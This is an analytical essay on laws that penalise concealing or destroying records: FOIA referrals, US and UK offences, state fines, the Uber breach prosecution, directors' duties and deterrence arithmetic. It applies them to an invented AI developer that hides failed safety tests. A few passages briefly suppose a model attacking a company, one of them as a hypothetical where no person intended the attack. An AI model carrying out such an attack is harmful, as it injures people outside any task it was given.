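The group asked the Special Counsel to investigate under a different law, 5 U.S.C. 1216, under which the Office "shall" investigate "any allegation" of arbitrary withholding under FOIA. The Office refused fifteen days later, saying it had no power to act until a court had met all three conditions, so the group sued.

In September 2023 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the Office had misread the law. The Office could investigate an allegation without a court finding, but another part of section 1216 says only that it "may" do so, and a court can't compel an act that the law leaves to an official's discretion. He told the Office to reconsider, and it again declined to investigate.

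The appeal court ended the case in October 2025 without deciding who had read the law correctly. In *America First Legal Foundation v. Jamieson Greer*, Judge Katsas (2025) held that the group lacked standing because it had not shown an injury the court was likely to remedy. The court found it too speculative that an investigation would help the group get the e-mails. That would require the Office to seek discipline, the board that hears civil service cases to impose it, and the Justice Department to respond by releasing the e-mails. The group also had no legal right to see what an investigation found. The court vacated Mehta's judgment and ordered him to dismiss the case.

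In October 2025 the Southeastern Legal Foundation, another conservative group, asked the Office to investigate the FBI, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, alleging that they had concealed records it requested in 2019. The foundation's *Follow-up to Request for Investigation of Arbitrary and Capricious Withholding of Information* (2026) repeated the request to open an investigation ten months later. The Office may have no power to examine some of these records, because section 1216 excludes foreign intelligence that another law or an executive order specifically bars agencies from disclosing.

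The Office also has little capacity for this work. With about 123 staff, it received 9,820 new cases of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 80 per staff member. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* describes units for personnel abuses, whistleblowers' disclosures, political activity and veterans' job rights, but none for withheld records.

Its independence is also in doubt. An acting head has led it since March 2025, and PEER's *Whistleblowing Surges as Avenues for Relief Dwindle* (2025) accused the White House of weakening the Office by removing its previous leader. If the Office finds against a Senate-confirmed presidential appointee, it has to leave the discipline to the President. An outside investigator is much less useful when the person under investigation, or that person's superior, can remove the investigator.

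### Criminal penalties, fines and a duty of candour

Under 18 U.S.C. 2071, anyone who wilfully and unlawfully conceals or destroys a record filed in a federal office can go to prison for up to three years, even if no requester has won a lawsuit. An official who had custody of the record also loses their post and can't hold another federal office. But prosecutors have to prove that the person acted wilfully, and they rarely learn of a deletion unless someone reports it. A separate law therefore requires agency heads to tell the Archivist of the United States about any unlawful destruction of records. If an agency head won't then help to recover the records, the Archivist must go to the Attorney General and inform Congress.

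In the United Kingdom, section 77 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by a fine, for anyone at a public authority to alter, destroy or conceal a record to stop a requester from getting information they are entitled to. The right to request records began in 2005, but the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, did not secure a conviction until 2020. A town clerk in Shropshire had deleted a recording of a council meeting after someone asked for it, and the court fined her £400.

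Convictions are so few partly because prosecutors must bring a case within six months of the offence. A requester may wait months for a refusal and then for the Commissioner's decision, so it can be too late to prosecute by the time anyone suspects a deletion. In 2013, Scotland changed its law so that the six months start when prosecutors have enough evidence, up to a limit of three years after the offence.

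A similar British offence applies to companies, but only when someone asks for their own personal data. In 2025 a court fined the director of a care home £1,100 for concealing or destroying records that a resident's daughter had requested. The law would protect an AI user's request for their own chat records, but not a request for a model's test results.

Washington State courts can fine an agency up to $100 for each day it wrongly withheld a record and award the money to the requester. In *Yousoufian v. Office of Ron Sims* (2010), a case about records on the financing of a sports stadium, the state's Supreme Court set the rate at $45 a day for 8,252 days, a total of $371,340. Daily fines make delay expensive and give requesters a reason to sue. But taxpayers pay them, and the official who withheld the record may lose nothing. Virginia instead fines officials personally, at $500 to $2,000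 for a first wilful violation, and can add up to $100 for each requested record they destroyed to avoid disclosure.

The UK government has proposed a broader duty of candour in response to the police cover-up after the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, in which 97 people died. An independent panel found in 2012 that 164 police statements had been significantly changed, and that criticism of the policing had been removed from 116 of them. In 2021 a judge stopped the trial of two retired officers and a solicitor charged over the changes. Altering the statements could not amount to perverting the course of justice, because they had gone to a public inquiry that was not a court.

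The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced in September 2025, would require public authorities and officials to be frank with inquiries and certain investigations, and to volunteer relevant information. An official who deliberately or recklessly broke this duty could go to prison for up to two years. The bill would also create a separate offence of misleading the public. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's next Commons debate during a dispute over how the duty would apply to the intelligence services. Anyone relying on the duty would need to check whether Parliament has since passed the bill and ministers have brought the duty into force.

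The first prosecution under the existing duty of candour in English healthcare suggests that the penalties could be modest in practice. In 2020, a hospital trust in Plymouth paid £12,565, of which £1,600 was the fine, because it had not been open with a patient's family after her death.

To compare these laws, suppose a public laboratory ran the 60 trials in the invented case and a manager there deleted the logs to hide the 18 failures.

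| Law | When it would apply | Who would face the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FOIA referral | After a requester sued and a court met all three conditions | The employee mainly responsible |
| US crime of destroying federal records | As soon as the manager wilfully and unlawfully deleted the logs | The manager |
| UK section 77 | Only if someone had already requested the logs and was entitled to them | The manager |
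| Washington State's daily fines | After a requester sued and won | The laboratory |
| Virginia's personal fines | After a requester sued and the court found intent to avoid disclosure | The manager |
| UK duty of candour, if in force | If the laboratory or manager hid the deletion from an inquiry or investigation that the law covers | The laboratory, the manager or both |

A manager who deleted the logs before anyone knew they existed would escape most of these penalties. Only the federal crime clearly applies from the moment of deletion, when a penalty would best protect the evidence.

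### When a developer's record reaches a public body

When a developer files a record with a public body, it becomes that body's record, but the public may still have no right to see it. For example, FOIA exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2019 that this exemption covers information a business normally keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it confidential.

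SB 53's exemption from California's public records law is broader because it covers whole categories of records: incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the Attorney General. The Office of Emergency Services must also restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish the internal-use assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the removal of this requirement among the amendments made to address opponents' concerns. Defenders of the exemption can therefore argue that it was one of the concessions needed to pass the bill, and that a confidential filing is much better than none.

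Secrecy may also make the filings more useful. A developer can explain in a confidential report which safeguard failed and how, but if it expects journalists to read the report, it has a reason to let lawyers cut it to the minimum. Publishing the report could also reveal a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. The case for secrecy is stronger for employees' reports, because the details could identify the author even with the name removed.

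The argument about candour has limits because developers must file incident reports anyway, so secrecy should affect how much they write more than whether they file. Even without the exemption, California's public records law could have protected trade secrets and security details through redactions, with a judge to settle disputes. A blanket exemption also hides harmless facts, such as a report's date and the name of the developer that filed it.

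Those facts would help outsiders notice a missing report. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, so a company attacked by a model could send its own account. But the company couldn't use the public records law to find out whether the developer had reported the attack or described it truthfully. If the office received two conflicting accounts and did nothing, the public would have no way to tell. The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports with legislators and other agencies, which provides some oversight, but no one can make them.

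The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which received Cruise's false report, publishes data from the crash reports that makers of automated vehicles must file. The data includes the companies' names, but companies can ask the agency to withhold confidential details. California could similarly publish the developer's name, the filing date and the category of each incident, with a delay if the weakness could still be exploited. It could keep the full reports and everything employees send confidential.

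The exemption restricts access to these filings but does not allow anyone to destroy them. A California official who wilfully destroys a record in their custody can go to prison for up to four years, but a developer that deletes its own raw test logs might not violate SB 53.

### What a company could copy

A developer could adopt three features of the FOIA referral without a new law: a neutral finding, an automatic referral and an investigator outside the chain of command. The developer would have to avoid the weaknesses that have left the federal version unused.

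The neutral finding should come from someone who could not have removed the record and does not report to anyone who could, such as an outside auditor or an independent director. They should ask only whether the missing or altered record raises questions about someone's conduct. If they had to decide whether anyone was guilty, they would probably hold back, as the judge in Louisiana did, and they would be judging the accused person before that person had a chance to answer.

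Once that finding is in writing, the company's rules should require a referral within, say, two working days. Executives should not be able to cancel the referral by producing the record late or settling with the person who complained. Federal agencies can avoid a referral in either of these ways, so an official who gives in just before losing in court is safer than one who keeps fighting and loses.

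An automatic rule will also produce false alarms. If a developer runs 1,000 safety tests a year and staff misplace the results of 2 per cent, the rule will produce 20 referrals in which nobody hid anything. The investigator could start each one with a day's check of the storage history and close it if the record was found and the explanation was innocent. That would take 20 days a year, which is little work for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

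The investigator should answer to the independent directors, and only they should be able to end the appointment or cut the investigator's budget. Federal agencies can't use common-law privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, to keep documents from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel. A developer could usefully give its investigator the same access. If the investigator is the directors' own law firm, the company can usually share its lawyers' advice with the firm without giving up privilege against outsiders.

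Federal agencies must carry out the discipline that the Special Counsel recommends after a court's referral. An AI developer's board may not want to make such recommendations binding, since it remains responsible for the company, but it could promise either to follow each one or to record its reasons for refusing and let an auditor read them.

Under these rules, the defective version of the invented case would not have needed an alert director. An auditor comparing the test plan with the files would have found 60 planned trials but no logs, and written that this raised questions. Even if the head of testing had quickly restored the logs from the Thursday backup, the investigator would still have asked who deleted them on Friday.

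## What companies and individuals stand to lose

An investigator with the power to ask that question costs money and can delay a launch. A developer is more likely to appoint one if it stands to lose more by hiding a failed test than by admitting the failure. For a company with yearly revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $300 million under the EU's AI Act. The managers who decided to hide the result usually pay none of the fine.

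### Fines and lawsuits against the company

California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A large frontier developer can incur one by failing to publish or file a compliant document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The act contains no rule for counting violations. In the invented case, the Attorney General could plausibly claim three: an incomplete transparency report, a misleading sentence in it, and the deletion of logs that the developer had promised to keep.

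Legislators had considered much larger penalties. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum of $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The limits were 10 per cent of that cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for later ones.

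Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently breaches its duties under the Act, gives false or incomplete answers, or refuses access to a model. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so most fines should fall below the maximum.

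General consumer-protection law can produce fines just as large. California's Unfair Competition Law, on which the state's suit against OpenAI relies, sets a maximum penalty of only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 for each misleading brochure, set of instructions or other item, and the appeals court upheld the penalty for about 240,000 of them. Nobody knows how a court would count one false sentence in a report on a website. At the maximum rate, the state would need 120,000 violations to reach $300 million.

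The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking an earlier order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking such an order. A developer's first settlement with the FTC may therefore cost it little but expose it to a large fine if it makes another false statement.

Investors can sue over a half-truth about a model's safety, and people the model harms can sue for their injuries. SB 53 leaves such claims intact. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) describes a suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself. In such a case, a hidden test result could be the most damaging evidence against a developer, because it would show that the company knew of the danger. California also lets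 juries add punitive damages for fraud or a conscious disregard for safety.

### Crimes by individuals

A company can often pay its managers' legal bills, but the managers themselves would serve any prison sentence. Section 1519 of the US criminal code sets a maximum sentence of 20 years for anyone who knowingly alters, destroys, conceals or falsifies a record in order to obstruct a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. It can apply before an investigation has begun. Congress added the section in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron's auditors shredded documents.

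Justice Elena Kagan has called falsifying a document to impede an investigation "relatively easy to prove", according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. The court overturned Ahmad Abouammo's conviction for that offence in June 2026 because prosecutors had tried him in San Francisco, although he had created a fake invoice in Seattle and e-mailed it to an FBI agent. Under that ruling, an engineer who falsifies a log while working from another state would have to stand trial in that state.

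In the invented case, the head of testing wrote that the logs must be gone before anyone compared them with the published report. The message shows an intent to conceal, but a prosecutor using section 1519 would also have to connect that intent to a federal matter. The FTC's power over deceptive statements might supply one, especially if the message had mentioned regulators. A filing with California's Office of Emergency Services would not, because that is a state office. California also makes it a crime to destroy evidence that someone knows is about to be produced in an investigation, but only a misdemeanour.

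Section 1505 makes it a crime to obstruct a federal agency proceeding that is already under way or an inquiry by Congress, punishable by up to five years in prison. The defendant must know about the proceeding and act "corruptly", which the code defines to include withholding or concealing a document for an improper purpose. Prosecutors used this section against Joe Sullivan.

### Joe Sullivan and the Uber breach

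In 2014 a hacker found a digital key to Uber's stored data in public code on GitHub, and the FTC began to investigate the company's security. Uber then hired Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as its chief security officer. He briefed the FTC's staff and testified under oath in November 2016.

Ten days after testifying, Sullivan learned that hackers had breached Uber again through the same weakness, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. They had taken records on about 57 million users and drivers. Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards researchers for reporting security flaws, and had them sign non-disclosure agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data.

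No one at Uber told the FTC about the breach. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, writes that Sullivan approved new statements in which Uber told the agency that its stored data was encrypted, although the breach had shown that some of it was not. When a new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. The FTC withdrew from the settlement it had provisionally accepted and prepared another with more reporting duties.

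In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision of a felony, which means knowingly concealing a serious crime. He faced up to eight years in prison, according to Associated Press' *Uber’s former chief security officer convicted over cover-up of 2016 data breach* (2022). Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but in May 2023 Judge William Orrick gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and, according to Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023), 200 hours of community service.

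Orrick had received 186 letters about the sentence, including one signed by more than 50 security chiefs, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. Some of the writers feared prison for doing their jobs. Orrick thought they might not understand the facts. But he also asked why prosecutors had not charged Uber's former chief executive, Travis Kalanick, whom he called "at least as culpable". The prosecutor declined to answer.

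Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello (2026), who represent Sullivan, say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that Kalanick approved the payment and that 31 other employees knew of the incident, including the in-house lawyer who managed the FTC's case. The prosecutors say that Sullivan kept it from every lawyer handling that case. Sullivan's lawyers also quote Orrick's view that the payment helped to solve the problem and was not itself a cover-up. Containing the stolen data protected Uber's customers, but the FTC was still about to settle on the basis of false information.

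The Ninth Circuit upheld Sullivan's conviction in March 2025. He had argued that he had no duty of his own to disclose the hack to the FTC. Judge McKeown replied that Uber had that duty, as both sides accepted, and that a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty is guilty even if the duty isn't theirs. She did not decide whether silence can be obstruction when nobody has a duty to speak. She also held that the non-disclosure agreements could not make the hack lawful retroactively. The court amended the opinion that November and refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to review it on 29 June 2026, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026).

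The ruling matters to managers at AI developers because a head of testing who has no personal duty to send anything to the FTC could still commit a crime by stopping the company from sending what it is required to send. Misprision would be much harder to prove if the hidden event was an attack by a model. Prosecutors must show that someone committed the underlying felony, and they may be unable to do so if no person intended the attack.

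### Why such prosecutions are rare

Axios described Sullivan's case as probably the first in which a security executive faced criminal charges for mishandling a breach. The evidence against him was unusually good. He had testified about the same weakness days earlier and had written or approved false documents, and his own words showed why he wanted secrecy. At General Motors, by contrast, investigators struggled to find anyone who had made the decision about the ignition switch.

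Uber's breach stayed hidden for about a year and came out only because the company changed its chief executive. Someone who conceals a record from colleagues as well as regulators may never be investigated. Most AI safety records have so far not been part of any federal proceeding that hiding them could obstruct, although the FTC's inquiry into the industry may change that.

Prosecutors often find it easier to settle with the company. Uber avoided prosecution in 2022 by admitting that its staff had concealed the breach and by helping with the case against Sullivan. It had already paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia, nearly 3,000 times his fine. Prosecutors also settled with Cruise and General Motors, and charged no individuals in either case.

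People who deceive investors can fare much worse. Ramesh Balwani, a former executive of the blood-testing company Theranos, is serving a sentence of nearly 13 years for fraud. In October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear his challenge to the conviction (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). Federal sentencing guidelines tie the punishment for fraud closely to the money that victims lost, but a regulator that doesn't get a test result has no comparable loss to add up.

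Future defendants in cases like Sullivan's may not get probation. Judge Orrick told Sullivan that he had received a break because his case was "the first of its kind", and that later offenders should expect time in custody, though other judges are free to disagree.

### Directors' duty to watch for serious risks

A director who never heard about a hidden test has probably committed no crime, but shareholders may still have a claim. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware (The San Francisco Standard), so that state's law governs its directors. In the 1996 Caremark case, a Delaware judge held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious legal risks to them. They can be liable if they never try, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings.

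The Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell ice cream had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had known of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular procedure for hearing about the subject. Because Blue Bell made only food, the court treated food safety as central to the business and let the shareholders' suit go ahead. The parties settled for $60 million.

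Shareholders could make a similar argument about an AI developer whose board had no regular way to hear about dangerous test results. SB 53's quarterly reports to directors make it harder for them to claim they didn't know. In the invented case, the appendix with the engineer's report was a warning. But overlooking one appendix would probably not be enough for shareholders to win, because they must prove bad faith, not just carelessness. The judge in Caremark thought that few theories in company law were harder to win on.

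The duty also protects the company rather than the public. Any damages go to the company, and the directors' insurers often pay them, as they did in Boeing's $237.5 million settlement after two crashes of its 737 Max. If nobody discovers a hidden failure, the company has no loss for its shareholders to sue over.

### The incentive in numbers

Suppose admitting the 18 failures would have delayed the developer's launch and cost it $100 million. A company that cared only about money would conceal them unless the expected penalty was more than $100 million. The expected penalty is *p* × (*F* + *L*), where *p* is the chance of being caught and punished, *F* is the fines and *L* is any lawsuit costs that concealment adds.

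A $1 million penalty can't satisfy this condition even if detection is certain. With yearly revenue of $10 billion, the developer takes in $1 million about every 53 minutes. The table covers different numbers of violations and a settlement the size of Uber's.

| What the developer pays if caught | Total | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| One SB 53 violation | $1 million | No chance is high enough |
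| Three SB 53 violations | $3 million | No chance is high enough |
| Three violations and a $148 million settlement | $151 million | 66 per cent |
| 200 SB 53 violations | $200 million | 50 per cent |
| The maximum EU fine | $300 million | 33 per cent |
| The EU fine, three violations and the settlement | $451 million | 22 per cent |

SB 53's penalties alone could deter this company only if it was certain to be caught and California could prove more than 100 violations. How a court counts violations therefore matters more than almost anything else in the act.

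The chance of punishment is probably low, at about 21 per cent based on the illustrative figures for the seven steps of accountability. At that rate, a fine would have to exceed $477 million to deter, and the maximum EU fine is well below that. Better detection would help. Attorney General Bonta announced plans in 2025 to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). If such hires raised the chance of punishment from 21 to 40 per cent, the expected cost of a $300 million fine would rise from $63 million to $120 million, which is enough to change the decision, though the same increase would make no difference if the fine were $1 million.

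This model leaves out, among other things, the delay before fines are paid and penalties other than fines. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a $300 million fine payable in five years is worth only $186 million today, which raises the chance needed from 33 to 54 per cent. But a court may also order a company to change or stop what it is doing. Cruise's fines were only about $2 million, but California also suspended its driverless permits, which halted its business there. AI developers don't need a comparable licence to train a model.

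The calculation also ignores the harm, mostly to other people, that the model might do with weak safeguards. It treats the chance of detection as fixed, although someone who deletes the logs is trying to lower it. Many people would refuse to lie about a biological weapons test even if they stood to gain by it, so the numbers describe the pressure on them but don't predict what they will do.

### What pulls managers and staff each way

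The people who decide whether to hide a result have different financial incentives from the company. Suppose the head of testing will get a $1 million bonus if the model launches on time, but would lose that bonus and $5 million in unvested shares if dismissed for concealment. Hiding the result pays as long as the chance of dismissal is below one in six. The size of the company's fine hardly affects this calculation, except by giving the company more reason to look for concealment.

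Equity can encourage honesty or silence. A manager caught hiding safety results may lose unvested shares, but a successful launch makes those shares worth more, and an engineer who objects to the launch may lose theirs too. A company can encourage honesty by not tying bonuses to the launch date for anyone who runs safety tests. Researchers also have reputations to protect, and may struggle to find another safety job if they are known for hiding results, or to get promoted if they are known for delaying launches.

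Insurance weakens some penalties. Policies for directors and executives usually pay legal costs and settlements but exclude deliberate fraud once a court has established it, which gives defendants a reason to settle before judgment. California forbids insurers to cover penalties that the state wins under the Unfair Competition Law. An insurer may also cancel a policy if the company hid a known danger when applying for it, so concealment can leave a developer without cover for an accident caused by that danger.

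Under a policy the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company can avoid prosecution if it promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. A company that narrowly misses those conditions can get 75 per cent off its fine, and others that cooperate can get up to 50 per cent off. If the fine were the only penalty, a company would gain by reporting for a 75 per cent discount whenever it thought its chance of being caught was above 25 per cent, or above 50 per cent for a 50 per cent discount.

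That credit goes to the company, which earns it largely by handing over evidence against individuals. This gives a manager who has hidden a record a motive to keep it from the company too, as Sullivan did when his new chief executive asked about the breach. Internal credit for owning up quickly would reduce that motive, provided it doesn't extend to people who planned the concealment.

### Whether heavy liability discourages record-making

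Engineers may stop writing candid notes if they expect every one to reach a courtroom. The law professor Jennifer Arlen made the economic version of this argument in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A company that monitors its staff prevents some crimes but also produces evidence of the rest. If it pays a large fine for each crime that comes to light, monitoring may increase the total it pays, so it may be better off not monitoring.

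In the invented case, suppose that before the 60 trials the developer thought there was a 30 per cent chance of finding a fault that would cost $100 million in delay. Skipping the trials would save it $30 million on average. A $1 billion fine for hiding results would stop it from running the trials and concealing what it found, but it could avoid both the fine and the delay by never running them, which would leave the public no safer.

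The best response is to penalise skipped tests as well. An auditor can compare a test plan with the results far more easily than a prosecutor can prove intent. If auditors caught 90 per cent of skipped tests, a penalty of a little over $33 million would outweigh the $30 million saving. SB 53's maximum penalty is far too low for that. The developer can also promise fewer tests next time, and to prevent that, a law would have to specify some of the tests itself.

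Legislators can also treat bad results differently from hidden ones. A developer that fails a test should face only the repairs and the delay, but one that conceals the failure should face a heavy penalty. The distinction is harder to maintain in private lawsuits, where an honest record of a known fault can still help an injured person win, which discourages candour. But the same record may protect a developer that acted on it, since documents make it much easier to claim SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

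Engineers also need records to do their work. A team that doesn't write down how attackers got past its safeguards will struggle to fix them, so even a company with no interest in the law has a reason to keep some logs. It has less reason to keep summaries explaining the logs to executives, so fear that records will be used against the company may discourage these summaries most.

There is little evidence on how people respond. The security chiefs' letters show that Sullivan's prosecution frightened some of them, but they were asking a judge for leniency. According to The Record, Sullivan's lawyer told the court that the case had pushed companies towards disclosing breaches even where the law was unsettled. Both effects could be real, because companies could tell regulators more about incidents they can't hide and still keep fewer written records of incidents they can hide.

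### Companies and public bodies compared

Officials who withhold records don't get launch bonuses or shares, but silence can spare them embarrassment and protect a budget or a superior. Their institutions may also have money at stake. The Los Angeles Times reported that AI companies attracted $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026 and that, according to budget projections, this money is helping to turn the state's deficit into a surplus. A state that depends on an industry has a reason to go easy on it, although California did sue OpenAI.

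The two differ most clearly in who can start asking questions. They are much more alike in who bears the losses, usually people who had no part in the decision to withhold the records.

| | AI developer in the US | US federal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Default duty | May stay silent unless a law or its own promise requires disclosure | Must release records on request unless an exemption or exclusion applies |
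| Who may demand records | Regulators, courts, legislative committees and opponents in lawsuits; auditors where a law or contract gives them access | Anyone |
| Who investigates | Usually the company first, then attorneys general, the FTC, the EU AI Office or prosecutors | Inspectors general and prosecutors; the Special Counsel after a court referral, which courts almost never make |
| Who pays | Shareholders and sometimes insurers; managers rarely | Taxpayers; officials rarely |
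| Job protection | The company can dismiss most staff without giving a reason; whistleblower laws protect some who report | Most career staff can appeal against dismissal; whistleblower laws protect many who report |
| What officials or managers gain from silence | Bonuses, more valuable shares and an on-time launch | Less embarrassment and a safer budget or career, but no share of any profit |
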